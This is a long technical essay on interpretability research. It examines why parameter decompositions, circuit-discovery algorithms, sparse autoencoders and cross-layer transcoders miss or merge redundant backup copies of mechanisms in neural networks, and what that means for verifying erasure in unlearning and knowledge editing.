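None of these figures shows how many copies the decomposition has dropped. If B is a strong copy of a credited component A, removing B barely increases the divergence, regardless of the number of steps. A perfectly robust decomposition could therefore lack the second copy of every redundant mechanism. The 40 nats must come from something else, such as missing suppressors, mechanisms with no credited copy, or many small effects that add up.

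### How much robustness is too much?

Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness because, in theoretical models of superposition, circuits that are not in use on an input still add slight interference. Most of this interference cancels as long as its signs are unrelated.

Suppose there are 1,000 such circuits, and each one randomly raises or lowers the right token's score by 0.01 points. Their combined effect is typically about 0.3 points. A search with access to the signs can remove the roughly 500 circuits that raise the score and keep the rest, which lowers the score by about 5 points. This is the cancelling pair on a large scale. Protecting the output completely could require crediting hundreds of circuits, so the list would no longer be short.

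This is why their evaluation shares one set of masks across a batch. The circuits that help on one text may hurt on another, so the search cannot exploit the interference on all of them. If the batch has one prediction from each of 128 texts, and the signs of the interference are unrelated across texts, the average damage in the example falls from 5 points to about 0.35. The evaluation still detects a systematic flaw, where the same masks change the output on many texts.

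Sharing one set of masks across the whole dataset would be closer to what the researchers want, but they think it would take too much compute during training. Instead, each position in each of the 64 training texts has its own r values, and the limit comes from carrying those values over to new texts. When the researchers pruned the decomposition for a single prompt, they had no other texts to share masks with, so they let the search control only the subcomponents that had credit on that prompt and drew the other masks at random. A copy that the full decomposition had dropped would have received only random masks in that test.

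Interference also affects whether an adversarial search makes a redundant copy worth crediting. In the earlier example, copies A and B each add 8 points to the lead. If the search can use interference to take 5 points off, A alone leaves a lead of 3 points and an error of 0.049 nats, whereas A and B together leave 11 points and almost no error. Crediting B is then worthwhile as a safety margin. If the search can take off only 0.35 points, A alone leaves 7.65 points and an error of about 0.0005 nats, so dropping B again adds little error.

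So a harsher search could bring back some second copies, but only by making the output less certain. It would also add many harmless circuits to the list, without showing which additions were copies. A strong copy is easiest to lose under the masks that best avoid this problem. Researchers could check this by training the same decomposition against searches of different strengths on a network with known copies. The published comparison covers only training with and without the adversarial loss.

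Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest deciding based on which ablations a researcher might realistically perform, and on which inputs. If the decomposition is robust to those, failures under other masks may not matter. In their example, a researcher tries to erase some of a model's knowledge of biology by masking subcomponents that are important in biology texts but not elsewhere. The edited model should behave as before on every input where those subcomponents were not credited as important.

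This is a sensible standard for side effects, and adversarial training suits it well, but it doesn't establish whether the network has lost its biology knowledge. The subcomponents to be erased have credit on the biology texts, and a subcomponent with a score of 1 has its mask fixed at 1 in every random draw and adversarial search. Training therefore never tests the network on those texts with these subcomponents removed, which is the one ablation that would reveal a working copy.

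## Has a decomposition been shown to hide a backup copy?

A decomposition has been clearly shown to hide a backup copy only in a small network that researchers built to contain two copies of one mechanism. In language models, Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of hidden copies in one decomposition and none in another. Their test compares the damage from removing a credited subcomponent from the full network with the damage from removing it when everything uncredited is also switched off. Training does not include this comparison.

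### How targeted decomposition loses a copy

A researcher who cares about only a few inputs could run an ordinary decomposition on those inputs alone. Christensen and Smith (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025) did this with GPT-2 small and two sentences, one linking Kobe Bryant to basketball and one linking Tiger Woods to golf. They found 96 active subcomponents, and suppressing one or two in the original model made it much less likely to name the right sport. They warn that when a decomposition covers so little of a model, training can use the spare subcomponents to build a new, smaller circuit instead of finding the model's own.

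Vigouroux and Sharkey show a related problem in the toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions. If the decomposition only receives feature 2, it gets the weights for that feature right, but the weights for the other four are arbitrary because they have no effect on the loss. Ablating one of the resulting subcomponents could then have any effect on the network's output for inputs with the other features.

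Targeted decomposition prevents this by adding a second stream of data. On the target inputs, a few subcomponents must reproduce the network's output while an adversarial search weakens or removes Δ. On non-target inputs, drawn from the network's general training text, Δ stays fully on. The sparsity penalty applies to the subcomponents on both streams but never to Δ, so mechanisms that the network uses only on non-target inputs add nothing to the penalty as long as they stay in Δ.

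This means the method needs much less computation. For CSS code, it used about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition of the same four-layer model, and it found 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972.

If the target inputs need a mechanism that has two strong copies, A and B, the search over Δ forces only one of them, say A, to become a credited subcomponent. B can stay in Δ and keep working uncredited on the non-target inputs, where Δ is on. Neither stream creates training pressure to extract B.

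A full decomposition penalises the size of Δ, so most of B's weights should end up in subcomponents that a researcher can at least inspect. The targeted method does not require its subcomponents to add up to the original weights. In the CSS run, it also shrinks the weights of subcomponents that never get much credit, which moves their contents into Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that mechanisms in Δ are essentially lost.

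A short list of subcomponents is not evidence that a decomposition has hidden a backup copy. For the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the targeted decomposition of the four-layer model has 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition credits 1,708 on the same prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute this gap to merging. Training can combine two subcomponents in the same matrix into one if they are always active together and in the same proportion on the target inputs. We can't tell from the counts alone which subcomponents have merged and which are missing.

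### One ablation in two settings

The test needs a credited subcomponent, X, and two versions of the network. One is the full model. The other, the circuit, contains only the credited subcomponents, with everything else off. In each version, Vigouroux and Sharkey measure

increase = D(X removed) − D(X present),

where D is the KL divergence from the original model's output. They average this over the inputs on which X is active. In the full model, D is zero while X is present, so the increase is simply the error caused by removing X. The circuit already has some error, and the subtraction takes that into account.

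If X has a hidden copy, the copy can take over when X is removed from the full model, but not when X is removed from the circuit, where the copy is off. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore flag X if removing it adds more than 0.2 to the divergence in the circuit but less than 0.1 in the full model. The table covers all four combinations.

| | Small increase in the full model | Large increase in the full model |
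|---|---|---|
| Large increase in the circuit | Something uncredited makes up for X, possibly a hidden copy | The output depends on X, and nothing uncredited fully replaces it |
| Small increase in the circuit | X matters little on these inputs, or the circuit contains another copy of it | The circuit understates how much the network depends on X |

Layer 1 attention in the bracket example belongs in the bottom right cell, because removing it ruined the prediction in the original model but not in the circuit.

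An ablation in the full model alone cannot distinguish between the two cells on the left. On the same bracket prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues removed all but one of the credited output subcomponents of layer 3 attention from the original model. The probability of the closing bracket fell only from 0.547 to 0.498. The removed subcomponents might have a copy elsewhere, or they might contribute little.

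The top right cell is also easy to misread. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the remaining layer 3 subcomponent, the prediction collapsed. They think this subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations and does nothing more sophisticated. Removing a component can therefore do great damage even if it holds no information about the answer.

In the two-token example from the section on the sparsity penalty, if A is credited, B is hidden and each adds 8 points, removing A increases the divergence by 0.693 nats in the circuit and 0.00033 in the full model. The test would easily flag A. If each adds only 1 point, the increases are 0.261 and 0.067, and the test would still flag A, although these components counted as additive parts earlier because both are needed. A decomposition would drop such a weak part only if the penalty were hundreds of times higher than in the CSS run, so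 a flag in that run more probably comes from a strong copy.

### A toy model with two copies by design

Vigouroux and Sharkey needed a network with known copies to check that the test works. They trained a small transformer to take an input such as "7 =", with a number from 1 to 15, and repeat the number at the equals sign. The model has two attention layers with one head each, and no MLP layers. Only attention can move information from the number to the equals sign, so at least one of the two layers has to carry it.

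Training dropped each attention layer's contribution at random with a probability of 0.4, but always kept at least one of the two. Each layer therefore had to do the copying alone about 30 per cent of the time. By the end of training, either layer could do the copying on its own, and the final softmax acted as an OR gate.

Every signal must pass through a 64-by-64 matrix after the two attention layers and before the output. This final projection was never dropped during training, and the model has no second version of it, so it serves as a control for how the test behaves when a component has no backup copy.

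The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents. The test flagged many of the ones it did credit, because removing them damaged the circuit but hardly affected the full model, where an equivalent in Δ took over. This is the clearest evidence that a parameter decomposition can reproduce a network's output and still leave out a working copy, and it confirms that the test can detect such a copy.

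The model has only two layers that can copy a number, so a single hidden copy probably spans several of the "many" flagged subcomponents. Christensen and Smith decomposed a different toy transformer, which had to copy one of 128 possible tokens, and found that one value matrix needed about five active subcomponents at a time. They think a single rank-one piece cannot carry enough information to identify the token.

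The toy model is also an easy case for the test. Random dropping forced each layer to replace the other almost completely, whereas language models often compensate only partly. Without the number, the model could only guess among 15 options, for a loss of about 2.7 nats, so the difference between a working copy and a missing one is large compared with the thresholds.

The test also can't show whether the toy model has two active copies or a primary and a backup. The later layer can read the earlier layer's output, so it could have learned to copy the number only when the earlier layer is missing.

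### Results in two language models

Vigouroux and Sharkey applied the test to two of their targeted decompositions. One has 248 subcomponents and covers the numpy and pandas prompts in a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. The other is the CSS decomposition of the four-layer model.

| Decomposition | Result | Vigouroux and Sharkey's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model | Many attention subcomponents flagged | The decomposition misses many redundant subcomponents |
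| numpy and pandas, 12 layers | No apparent hidden copies | It appears to capture all the relevant computation |
| CSS, four layers | Signs of some hidden copies | Preliminary evidence that it misses some redundant mechanisms |

The negative result for numpy and pandas is weak evidence by itself, because many ablations did more damage in the original model than in the circuit. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that the divergences are no longer comparable once an ablation derails the model, so the test can't give a clear answer for those subcomponents. A separate experiment provides stronger evidence. Ablating a few subcomponents erased the two completions from the model, but a full copy in Δ would have kept them working.

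The CSS result is suggestive, but the CSS circuit approximates the network less accurately. On CSS samples from outside its training data, the model built only from the credited subcomponents diverges from the original by about 0.6 nats. This is several times the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, so the test measures fairly small changes in a circuit that already makes substantial errors.

The CSS and Python results may differ because of the targets and training settings, rather than because CSS knowledge is redundant and Python knowledge is not. The CSS target covers a whole language instead of two three-token prompts, so far more subcomponents could have a hidden copy. The Python runs ended at p = 1, where two copies can share credit. When they do, both are in the circuit, so the test would not flag either. The CSS run ended with a lower exponent, which makes it more likely to drop a copy, and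 a weaker penalty, which makes it less likely to. Separating these effects would require running both targets on the same model with the same settings.

### What the test can miss, and what a flag means

Vigouroux and Sharkey say that the test works reliably for only a small fraction of subcomponents. It flags a subcomponent only if removing it causes measurable damage in the circuit and almost none in the full model, so it misses a copy that makes up for most, but not nearly all, of the damage. For example, if removing X adds 0.6 nats in the circuit and 0.2 in the full model, the rest of the network has made up for two thirds of the damage, but the test does not flag X.

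Averaging can also hide copies. Suppose X has a perfect hidden copy on half of the inputs where it is active and none on the other half. If removing X from the full model raises the loss by 0.693 nats on the inputs without a copy, the average increase is about 0.35, well above the limit of 0.1.

The test can also miss a copy when a network has more than two. Suppose that three copies each add 4 points in the two-token example and the penalty is 0.001 per credit. Crediting a second copy lowers the error by 0.018 nats, which is more than the penalty, so the decomposition credits it. Crediting the third would lower the error by only 0.0003 nats, so the decomposition leaves it out. Removing either credited copy from the circuit then adds only 0.018 nats of error because the other is still there, so the test flags neither and the third copy stays hidden.

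There can therefore be many hidden copies even when the test flags few components. But a flag does not always mean that the same mechanism exists twice. For example, a credited component A might raise the score of "px" after a number in CSS, while an uncredited component C lowers the scores of words that are not units. Either may be enough to keep the score of "px" the highest. Removing A then does little harm in the full model but a lot in the circuit, where C is off, so the test flags A. A and C are redundant in the sense used here, since "px" still scores highest if either one is removed. But C contains no second record that "px" follows numbers, so a researcher who searched Δ for one would not find it.

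Normalisation could also cause flags, because rescaling can offset part of an ablation's effect. The four-layer model has a normalisation step but the toy model does not, so the toy results can't show how often rescaling alone would cause a flag.

Vigouroux and Sharkey call their test coarse and the question "far from settled". That seems right, because they have shown that the failure can happen and that their test can detect it under favourable conditions, but not how common it is in language models.

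### Full decompositions remain untested

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of this test, a reply to it, or a version for a full decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues do not include a test for redundant copies in their suggestions for future work.

Bushnaq and colleagues' full decomposition does keep some overlapping mechanisms. In layer 1, a query subcomponent that responds to certain forms of "to be" works with two different key subcomponents. Both pairings help the model recognise a placeholder "it", as in "it is raining", but only one detects the "it" in "make it probable". The researchers describe the pairings' roles as overlapping but somewhat specialised. Overlap alone therefore does not remove a mechanism from the decomposition, as one would expect if each is needed on some inputs. This example does not show what would happen to two copies that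 are interchangeable on every input.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related check outside parameter decomposition, which removes a whole circuit instead of one piece at a time. The researchers looked for the connections that language models use to represent whether something is alive. After finding a circuit that reached a faithfulness score of at least 0.85, they deleted its connections and ran the same search on what was left. They found no strong, compact backup, but add that one could still exist if it were spread over many more connections, or if finding it required different data or a different objective.

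## Do other interpretability methods miss backup copies too?

Many other interpretability methods also miss backup copies, but in different ways. Ablating components one at a time tends to find neither of two copies. Searching for a small set of components that can produce the output tends to find only one, as a sparsity penalty does. Methods that replace layers with learned features can merge the two.

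### When an effect has two causes

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the problem to the definition of a cause that ablation relies on. Under this definition, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause.

Mueller illustrates the difficulty with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and the bottle shatters. Either rock would have been enough, so the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had been thrown. By the definition above, neither rock broke it. This is called overdetermination, and it also happens when a network has two active copies.

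In a variation called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had not thrown. Mueller gives backup heads as an example from neural networks, and writes that ordinary ablations would find the primary component but not the backup. That is true only if the backup is an imperfect replacement, because with a perfect one, ablating the primary would have no effect on the output. Real backups are often imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that if a backup restores 70 per cent of the primary's contribution, the missing 30 per cent is usually large enough to notice.

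Mueller also warned in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each one is detectable. Some components may look like copies only because the test prompts are too similar. For example, one neuron might respond to geographical terms and another to political terms, while both help to predict country names. Testing more varied prompts would distinguish the two neurons.

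Mueller argues against accepting a few missed components to keep the search manageable, because networks may store some kinds of mechanism redundantly more often than others. Researchers would then keep missing the same kinds.

A sparsity penalty leads to a different error, in which only one copy gets credit. The penalty applies to a whole list of components, and that list must include one of the copies to reproduce the output.

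### Breaking the output or restoring it

Researchers can also test a component by restoring it instead of removing it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe both tests using two similar prompts, such as a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in". Noising tests whether a component is necessary. It copies the component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and checks whether the model stops answering "Rome". Denoising tests whether the component is sufficient, by copying its activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and checking whether the model now answers "Rome".

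Chen and colleagues built a toy transformer in which two attention heads feed one unit. Each head contributes 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on, except that one head in the ADDER gate contributes 1.5. The unit computes its output from their sum, x. The table shows how that output changes when a researcher alters one head.

| Gate | Output | Noising one head (both start on) | Denoising one head (both start off) |
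|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 → 1 or 1.5 | 0 → 1 or 1.5 |

Noising and denoising both detect the two inputs of the ADDER gate. Noising also detects both inputs of the AND gate but neither input of the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. So denoising detects both copies when two are active, but it misses components that only work together.

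Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this drawback of denoising with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising finds the neuron, because restoring it brings back the answer, but misses the head, because restoring only the head leaves "Peace" missing.

Denoising, which copies an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one, would probably also miss a backup component. The primary was working in the clean run and the backup did almost nothing, so copying the backup's activation would add almost nothing to the corrupted run.

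### What circuit-discovery algorithms keep

Circuit-discovery algorithms automate these tests to find the connections, or edges, that a network uses for a task. Most of them use noising. Chen and colleagues compared three:

- ACDC removes edges one at a time and permanently leaves out any edge whose removal has little effect.
- EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge while all the others stay in place.
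- EdgePruning learns a mask for every edge and limits how many it keeps.

On the toy OR gate with noising, ACDC kept one of the two heads. It removed the first head, found no change and left it out. Removing the second head then stopped the output, so ACDC kept that one. The order of the search determines which head it keeps. EdgePruning also kept one, and its choice depended on the starting values of the masks. EAP found neither, because the gradient of the OR gate's output is zero when both heads are on.

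With denoising, ACDC, EdgePruning and EAP all found both heads of the OR gate, but on the AND gate ACDC and EdgePruning found only one head and EAP found none.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the smallest circuit that reproduces the output as well as possible needs every input of each AND and ADDER gate, but only one input of each OR gate. The sparsity penalty in a parameter decomposition produces the same result.

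To solve this, they combined the noising and denoising results. They tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. One task was the name completion described earlier. In another, the model had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and in the third it had to continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves".

For ACDC and EdgePruning, the combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as circuits found by noising alone. But removing a combined circuit hurt task performance more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges, as one would expect if noising had left working copies in the rest of the network. The difference was largest for EAP, which misses both inputs of an OR gate. EAP's noising circuits were also worse at reproducing the output than its combined circuits.

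If an algorithm picks one of two copies arbitrarily, repeated runs should give different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran each algorithm with 30 random seeds and counted how many edges differed between pairs of circuits. The table shows the average for noising minus the average for the combined method on the name task.

| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
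| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Noising circuits varied more in every case. The difference was smallest for EAP, which involves no arbitrary choice between copies if it finds neither. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger numbers in the lower rows to a growing number of OR gates. However, the numbers grow roughly in proportion to circuit size, so they are not evidence that larger circuits contain a greater share of OR gates. The combined circuits in the EdgePruning column come from averaging two separately trained sets of masks, which could make them more stable even in a network without OR gates.

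Chen and colleagues' combined method also assigns each edge to an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising does, or an ADDER gate if both do. In the name task, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads fed through an OR gate into a head that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. The three name movers fed the output through an ADDER gate.

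This is some evidence that GPT-2 small contains OR gates, which partly answers Mueller's doubt, though GPT-2 small is not a large model by current standards. It does not show how common OR gates are, because Chen and colleagues make the noising and denoising circuits about equally large. If the edge counts are exactly equal, the method must find as many AND edges as OR edges in any network. They also acknowledge that their contribution is mostly theoretical, since the combined circuits are not much better at reproducing the output.

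Ablating every possible combination of components would in principle find every copy, but there are too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size, and the model has far more edges than heads. Mueller therefore suggests greedy search as a compromise. However, ACDC is a greedy search, and with noising it still keeps only one input of an OR gate.

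### Sparse autoencoders and duplicated features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in a network as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary. These features describe the information at that point, not the components that put it there. If two attention heads add the same signal to a vector, an autoencoder applied to the vector afterwards receives only their sum, so it cannot show whether one head or two contributed.

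A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can also contain duplicate features. The usual L1 penalty adds up the activations of all the features, so if two features write the same vector, the penalty is the same whether one is active or both share the activation, as with identical predictors in the lasso. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) argues that the penalty suppresses a redundant copy because the copy does not improve the reconstruction, but this does not follow when the two features write the same vector.

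There is some evidence that duplicate features survive a sparsity penalty. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) reports that transcoders with spare capacity learned duplicate features under a plain L1 penalty. He got cleaner results with a different penalty, closer to a count of active features. *C²R* (2026) adds a further penalty to stop autoencoders from spreading one feature over several redundant ones. The method itself produces these duplicates, so they are not evidence that the network has two copies of a mechanism.

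Crosscoders show more clearly what happens to information that really is present twice. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that uses one dictionary for two sets of activations. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) applies crosscoders to a base model and its chat version. A concept that both models use can have one shared feature or a separate feature for each model. The L1 penalty is the same either way, because it weights each feature's activation by how much the feature writes. A count of active features favours the shared feature, since one feature is active instead of two.

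*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a crosscoder on exact copies by giving it the same layer 12 activations from Pythia-1.4B twice. When the penalty applied to both inputs jointly, or when the number of active features was fixed, no feature belonged to only one input. The crosscoder had to reconstruct both copies, so it merged them instead of dropping one. However, the test duplicated a whole set of activations rather than using two components that do the same job inside one network.

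Sparsity can also cause a method to credit a mechanism that doesn't exist in place of real ones. Olah trained a transcoder on a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately. In 5 per cent of the training data, he repeated a single point with three non-zero inputs. The transcoder learned a special feature for that point, and the three ordinary features stopped responding to it. This reduced the number of active features from three to one, but the network has no mechanism specific to that point. Olah describes the work as preliminary.

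### Copies across layers

Backup copies in a language model can sit in different layers, and a transcoder trained on a single layer cannot merge them. A cross-layer transcoder can, because each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

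Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1. They describe this as collapsing duplicate computations into a single feature, and regard it as an advantage because the result is easier to read.

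Their sparsity penalty favours this kind of merging. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to

tanh(c × w × a),

where a is the feature's activation, c is a constant and w is the length of all its output vectors joined into one. Suppose that a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, so w is √9, or 3. If c × a is 1, the penalty is tanh(3), or about 1.0. Nine separate features that each write to one layer would have a total penalty of 9 × tanh(1), or about 6.9.

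The reconstruction error explains why a cross-layer transcoder should merge active copies, whereas VPD drops one. VPD compares the final predictions, which barely change when a strong second copy is missing. A cross-layer transcoder has to match the MLP output of every layer, and the squared error there does not saturate, so leaving out the second copy would cause an error in its layer even if the model's final answer stayed the same. This follows from the two loss functions, but none of these papers tests it on a network with known copies.

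Merging can also hide interactions between features. In the per-layer version of the Copenhagen example, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two reinforce each other through later layers. The cross-layer version does not show this interaction, and Ameisen and colleagues say this makes it unfaithful to the extent that the original model works this way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates a similar failure in a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoder can replace several successive steps with a sum of one-step calculations that gives the same behaviour. A feature that writes to many layers may therefore stand for real copies or for a sequence of different steps.

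Counting features by layer can mislead for the same reason. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base and let it distribute 360 active features per token among the layers. Layer 16 received 14.36 on average and layer 36 only 0.90. They explain that features from earlier layers partly reconstruct the outputs of the last layers. A low feature count for a late layer therefore shows neither that the layer does little nor that it repeats earlier work.

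Cross-layer transcoders are much less suited to finding dormant backups, because they learn to reproduce the intact network, where a backup writes almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues also show only active features in their graphs by default, and acknowledge that this hides features suppressed by other features. The method would miss the backup heads of GPT-2 small for a different reason: the transcoders replace MLP layers, and the graphs keep attention patterns fixed.

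The table compares the methods on two strong copies that are both active.

| Method | What it does with the two copies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one component at a time | Finds neither | The other copy keeps the output intact |
| EAP with noising | Finds neither | The gradient is close to zero while both copies are on |
| ACDC with noising | Keeps one | After it leaves out one copy, the output depends on the other |
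| EdgePruning with noising | Keeps one | The second copy uses more edges without improving the fit |
| Denoising one component at a time | Finds both | Restoring either copy brings the output back |
| Parameter decomposition with a sparsity penalty | Usually credits one | The second copy adds more to the penalty than it saves in error |
| Sparse autoencoder that reads after both copies | Represents their combined signal | It receives only the sum of what they wrote |
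| Cross-layer transcoder | Can merge copies in different MLP layers | One feature that writes to several layers has a lower penalty than several features |

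## What does a missed copy cost, and how can it be found?

How much a missed copy matters depends on what a researcher wants to do with the decomposition. It matters very little for reproducing the network's output on familiar inputs, because the credited copy is enough.

A missed copy is a much bigger problem when predicting an ablation, because the list wrongly implies that removing the credited copy removes the mechanism. Vigouroux and Sharkey say the same problem threatens unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a trained model, because it requires erasing every instance of a fact.

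A researcher might also want to show that a network lacks some mechanism. Missing one of two copies does little harm here, since the other still shows that the mechanism exists. But the researcher would wrongly conclude that the mechanism is absent if training missed every copy, as it can with random masks, or if they deleted the credited copy and assumed there was no other. A dormant backup is especially easy to overlook in an edited network, because crediting it was unnecessary while the primary worked.

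### Erasing and rewiring two completions

The best test of erasure so far is Vigouroux and Sharkey's edit of the 12-layer model, which completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Some of the decomposition's 248 subcomponents matter only for the numpy prompt, some only for the pandas prompt, and some for both. A few of the shared ones have general functions, such as responding to the start of every line, so Vigouroux and Sharkey ablated only subcomponents that matter for just one of the prompts.

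This completely suppressed both completions, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. Δ was still in place, so this is evidence against a complete copy in Δ.

The researchers then rewired the completions instead of deleting them. They took a numpy subcomponent and a pandas subcomponent from the same matrix, swapped their write directions, and rescaled the outputs because the two subcomponents respond with different strengths. They did this for one pair in block 9's attention and one in its MLP. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary code.

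A hidden copy would have kept supporting the old completion. If it had been as strong as the rewired pathway, the two would have roughly tied, so any remaining support for the old answer was probably weaker than that pathway. The side effects were less tightly bounded than for erasure, with divergence below 0.1 on most tokens of general text. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs.

Bushnaq and colleagues made a similar edit to the four-layer model, changing the emoticons it predicts by altering the write direction of one subcomponent. Success with this kind of edit is weaker evidence against a hidden copy than successful erasure, because a strong enough new signal can outweigh a copy that still works.

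Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the numpy and pandas completions as relatively easy to unlearn because they are short memorised sequences. The rewired models predicted "np" and "pd" as before in unrelated contexts, so the rewiring changed only one use of the abbreviations.

CSS would be a harder test, because the comparison of the circuit with the full model suggested that some CSS mechanisms have hidden copies. Vigouroux and Sharkey could not simply ablate all 1,638 subcomponents of the CSS decomposition, because many are also active on other text. They subtracted individual CSS-specific subcomponents, including one that helps predict units such as "px" after a number, but did not try to erase a whole CSS rule. In the examples they show, the subtractions made CSS predictions worse and left other languages unchanged, so those subcomponents have no complete backup.

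### Facts that survive an edit

Research on knowledge editing has more examples of facts that survive editing, though few involve two interchangeable copies. Many editing methods locate the layers that seem to store a fact, then change the weights there. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) found that a model retrieves a fact from shallow MLP layers when asked about it directly, but from deeper ones when the fact is an unstated step in a longer question. An edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain can therefore work on direct questions but fail when the model must first work out "Spain".

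*ACE* (2025) reports the same kind of failure and attributes it partly to editing methods overlooking deeper layers. In both papers, the model seems to hold the fact in more than one place, but it uses those places for different questions, so they are not redundant copies on any one input. A full decomposition should credit each place on the inputs where the model uses it, but a targeted decomposition trained only on direct questions could leave the deeper one in Δ.

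*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes the closest match to an OR gate. Distinct sets of neurons store the same fact, and at least one set must be active for the model to get that fact right. If each set also stores other facts, a decomposition could credit both sets somewhere in the training data but only one on prompts about the shared fact. A researcher who looked only at those prompts would then delete only one set.

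Other cases of returning knowledge have more than one explanation. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines models that only appear to have unlearned something, and finds that certain attention heads remain active. These heads could belong to a second copy, or the unlearning could have only partly suppressed a single copy.

In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), an erased fact about the Eiffel Tower partly returned when the researchers later erased unrelated facts. In one case, the loss on the right answer fell from 8.91 nats to 4.85 over two further edits, raising its probability from about 0.01 to 0.8 per cent. In the unedited model, the loss was 0.05 nats, a probability of about 95 per cent. The paper calls this redistribution. A complete second copy would have kept the probability high straight after the first erasure, so the result is poor evidence for one. But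 it shows that researchers need to recheck a verified erasure after later edits.

### Removing the credited components and searching again

One way to look for a missed copy is to remove what the first search found and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* did this for circuits in July 2026, using pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should continue with a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should continue with an inanimate cause.

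The study gives a circuit its signals from the first sentence and the rest of the model its signals from the second, then measures how far the model's average preference shifts from inanimate nouns to people. This faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit restores the whole preference and 0 if it restores none. The researchers repeated the search after removing the whole circuit, and again after removing only its 20 highest-ranked connections.

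| Model | Connections in the circuit | Best score after removing the circuit | Best score after removing the top 20 | Score of the full model with the top 20 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.0002 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.00007 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.00003 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The last column makes the negative result more convincing. With the top 20 connections ablated, the full model had almost no preference left, so the second search is unlikely to have missed a strong copy that was still working. Ablating other sets of 20 high-ranked connections did far less damage, leaving scores of at least 0.58.

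The procedure has another limitation besides the researchers' own caveats about the objective, the data and the size of a possible backup. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer is among the most important in these circuits. If two later mechanisms both depend on that layer, cutting the connection disables both, and a second search finds neither. GPT-2's backup name movers, for example, copy names only if earlier parts of the network still identify the right one. Removing one stage of a circuit at a time would reduce this risk.

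The original circuit might also contain both copies, because the study's score does not saturate and each active copy would help a circuit reach the required 0.85. Removing that circuit would then remove both, so the second search can rule out a strong copy outside the circuit but not redundancy inside it.

To look for a missed copy, a researcher could ablate the credited subcomponents specific to a behaviour and check whether the behaviour survives. Ablating every credited subcomponent would also remove those that do general work, which would break the network and leave nothing to search for. If the behaviour survives, the researcher could train a second decomposition on the edited network to find out what produces it, which would require another training run. Nobody appears to have run this whole procedure on a parameter decomposition. The numpy and pandas erasure amounts to the first step,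 and the behaviour did not survive it.

### Ablating pairs and groups

Ablating two copies together exposes them directly. This works even if each copy consists of several subcomponents, as long as removing one essential subcomponent disables the whole copy. But there are many pairs to test. The 248 subcomponents of the numpy and pandas decomposition form 30,628 pairs, and the 9,972 of the full VPD decomposition form about 50 million.

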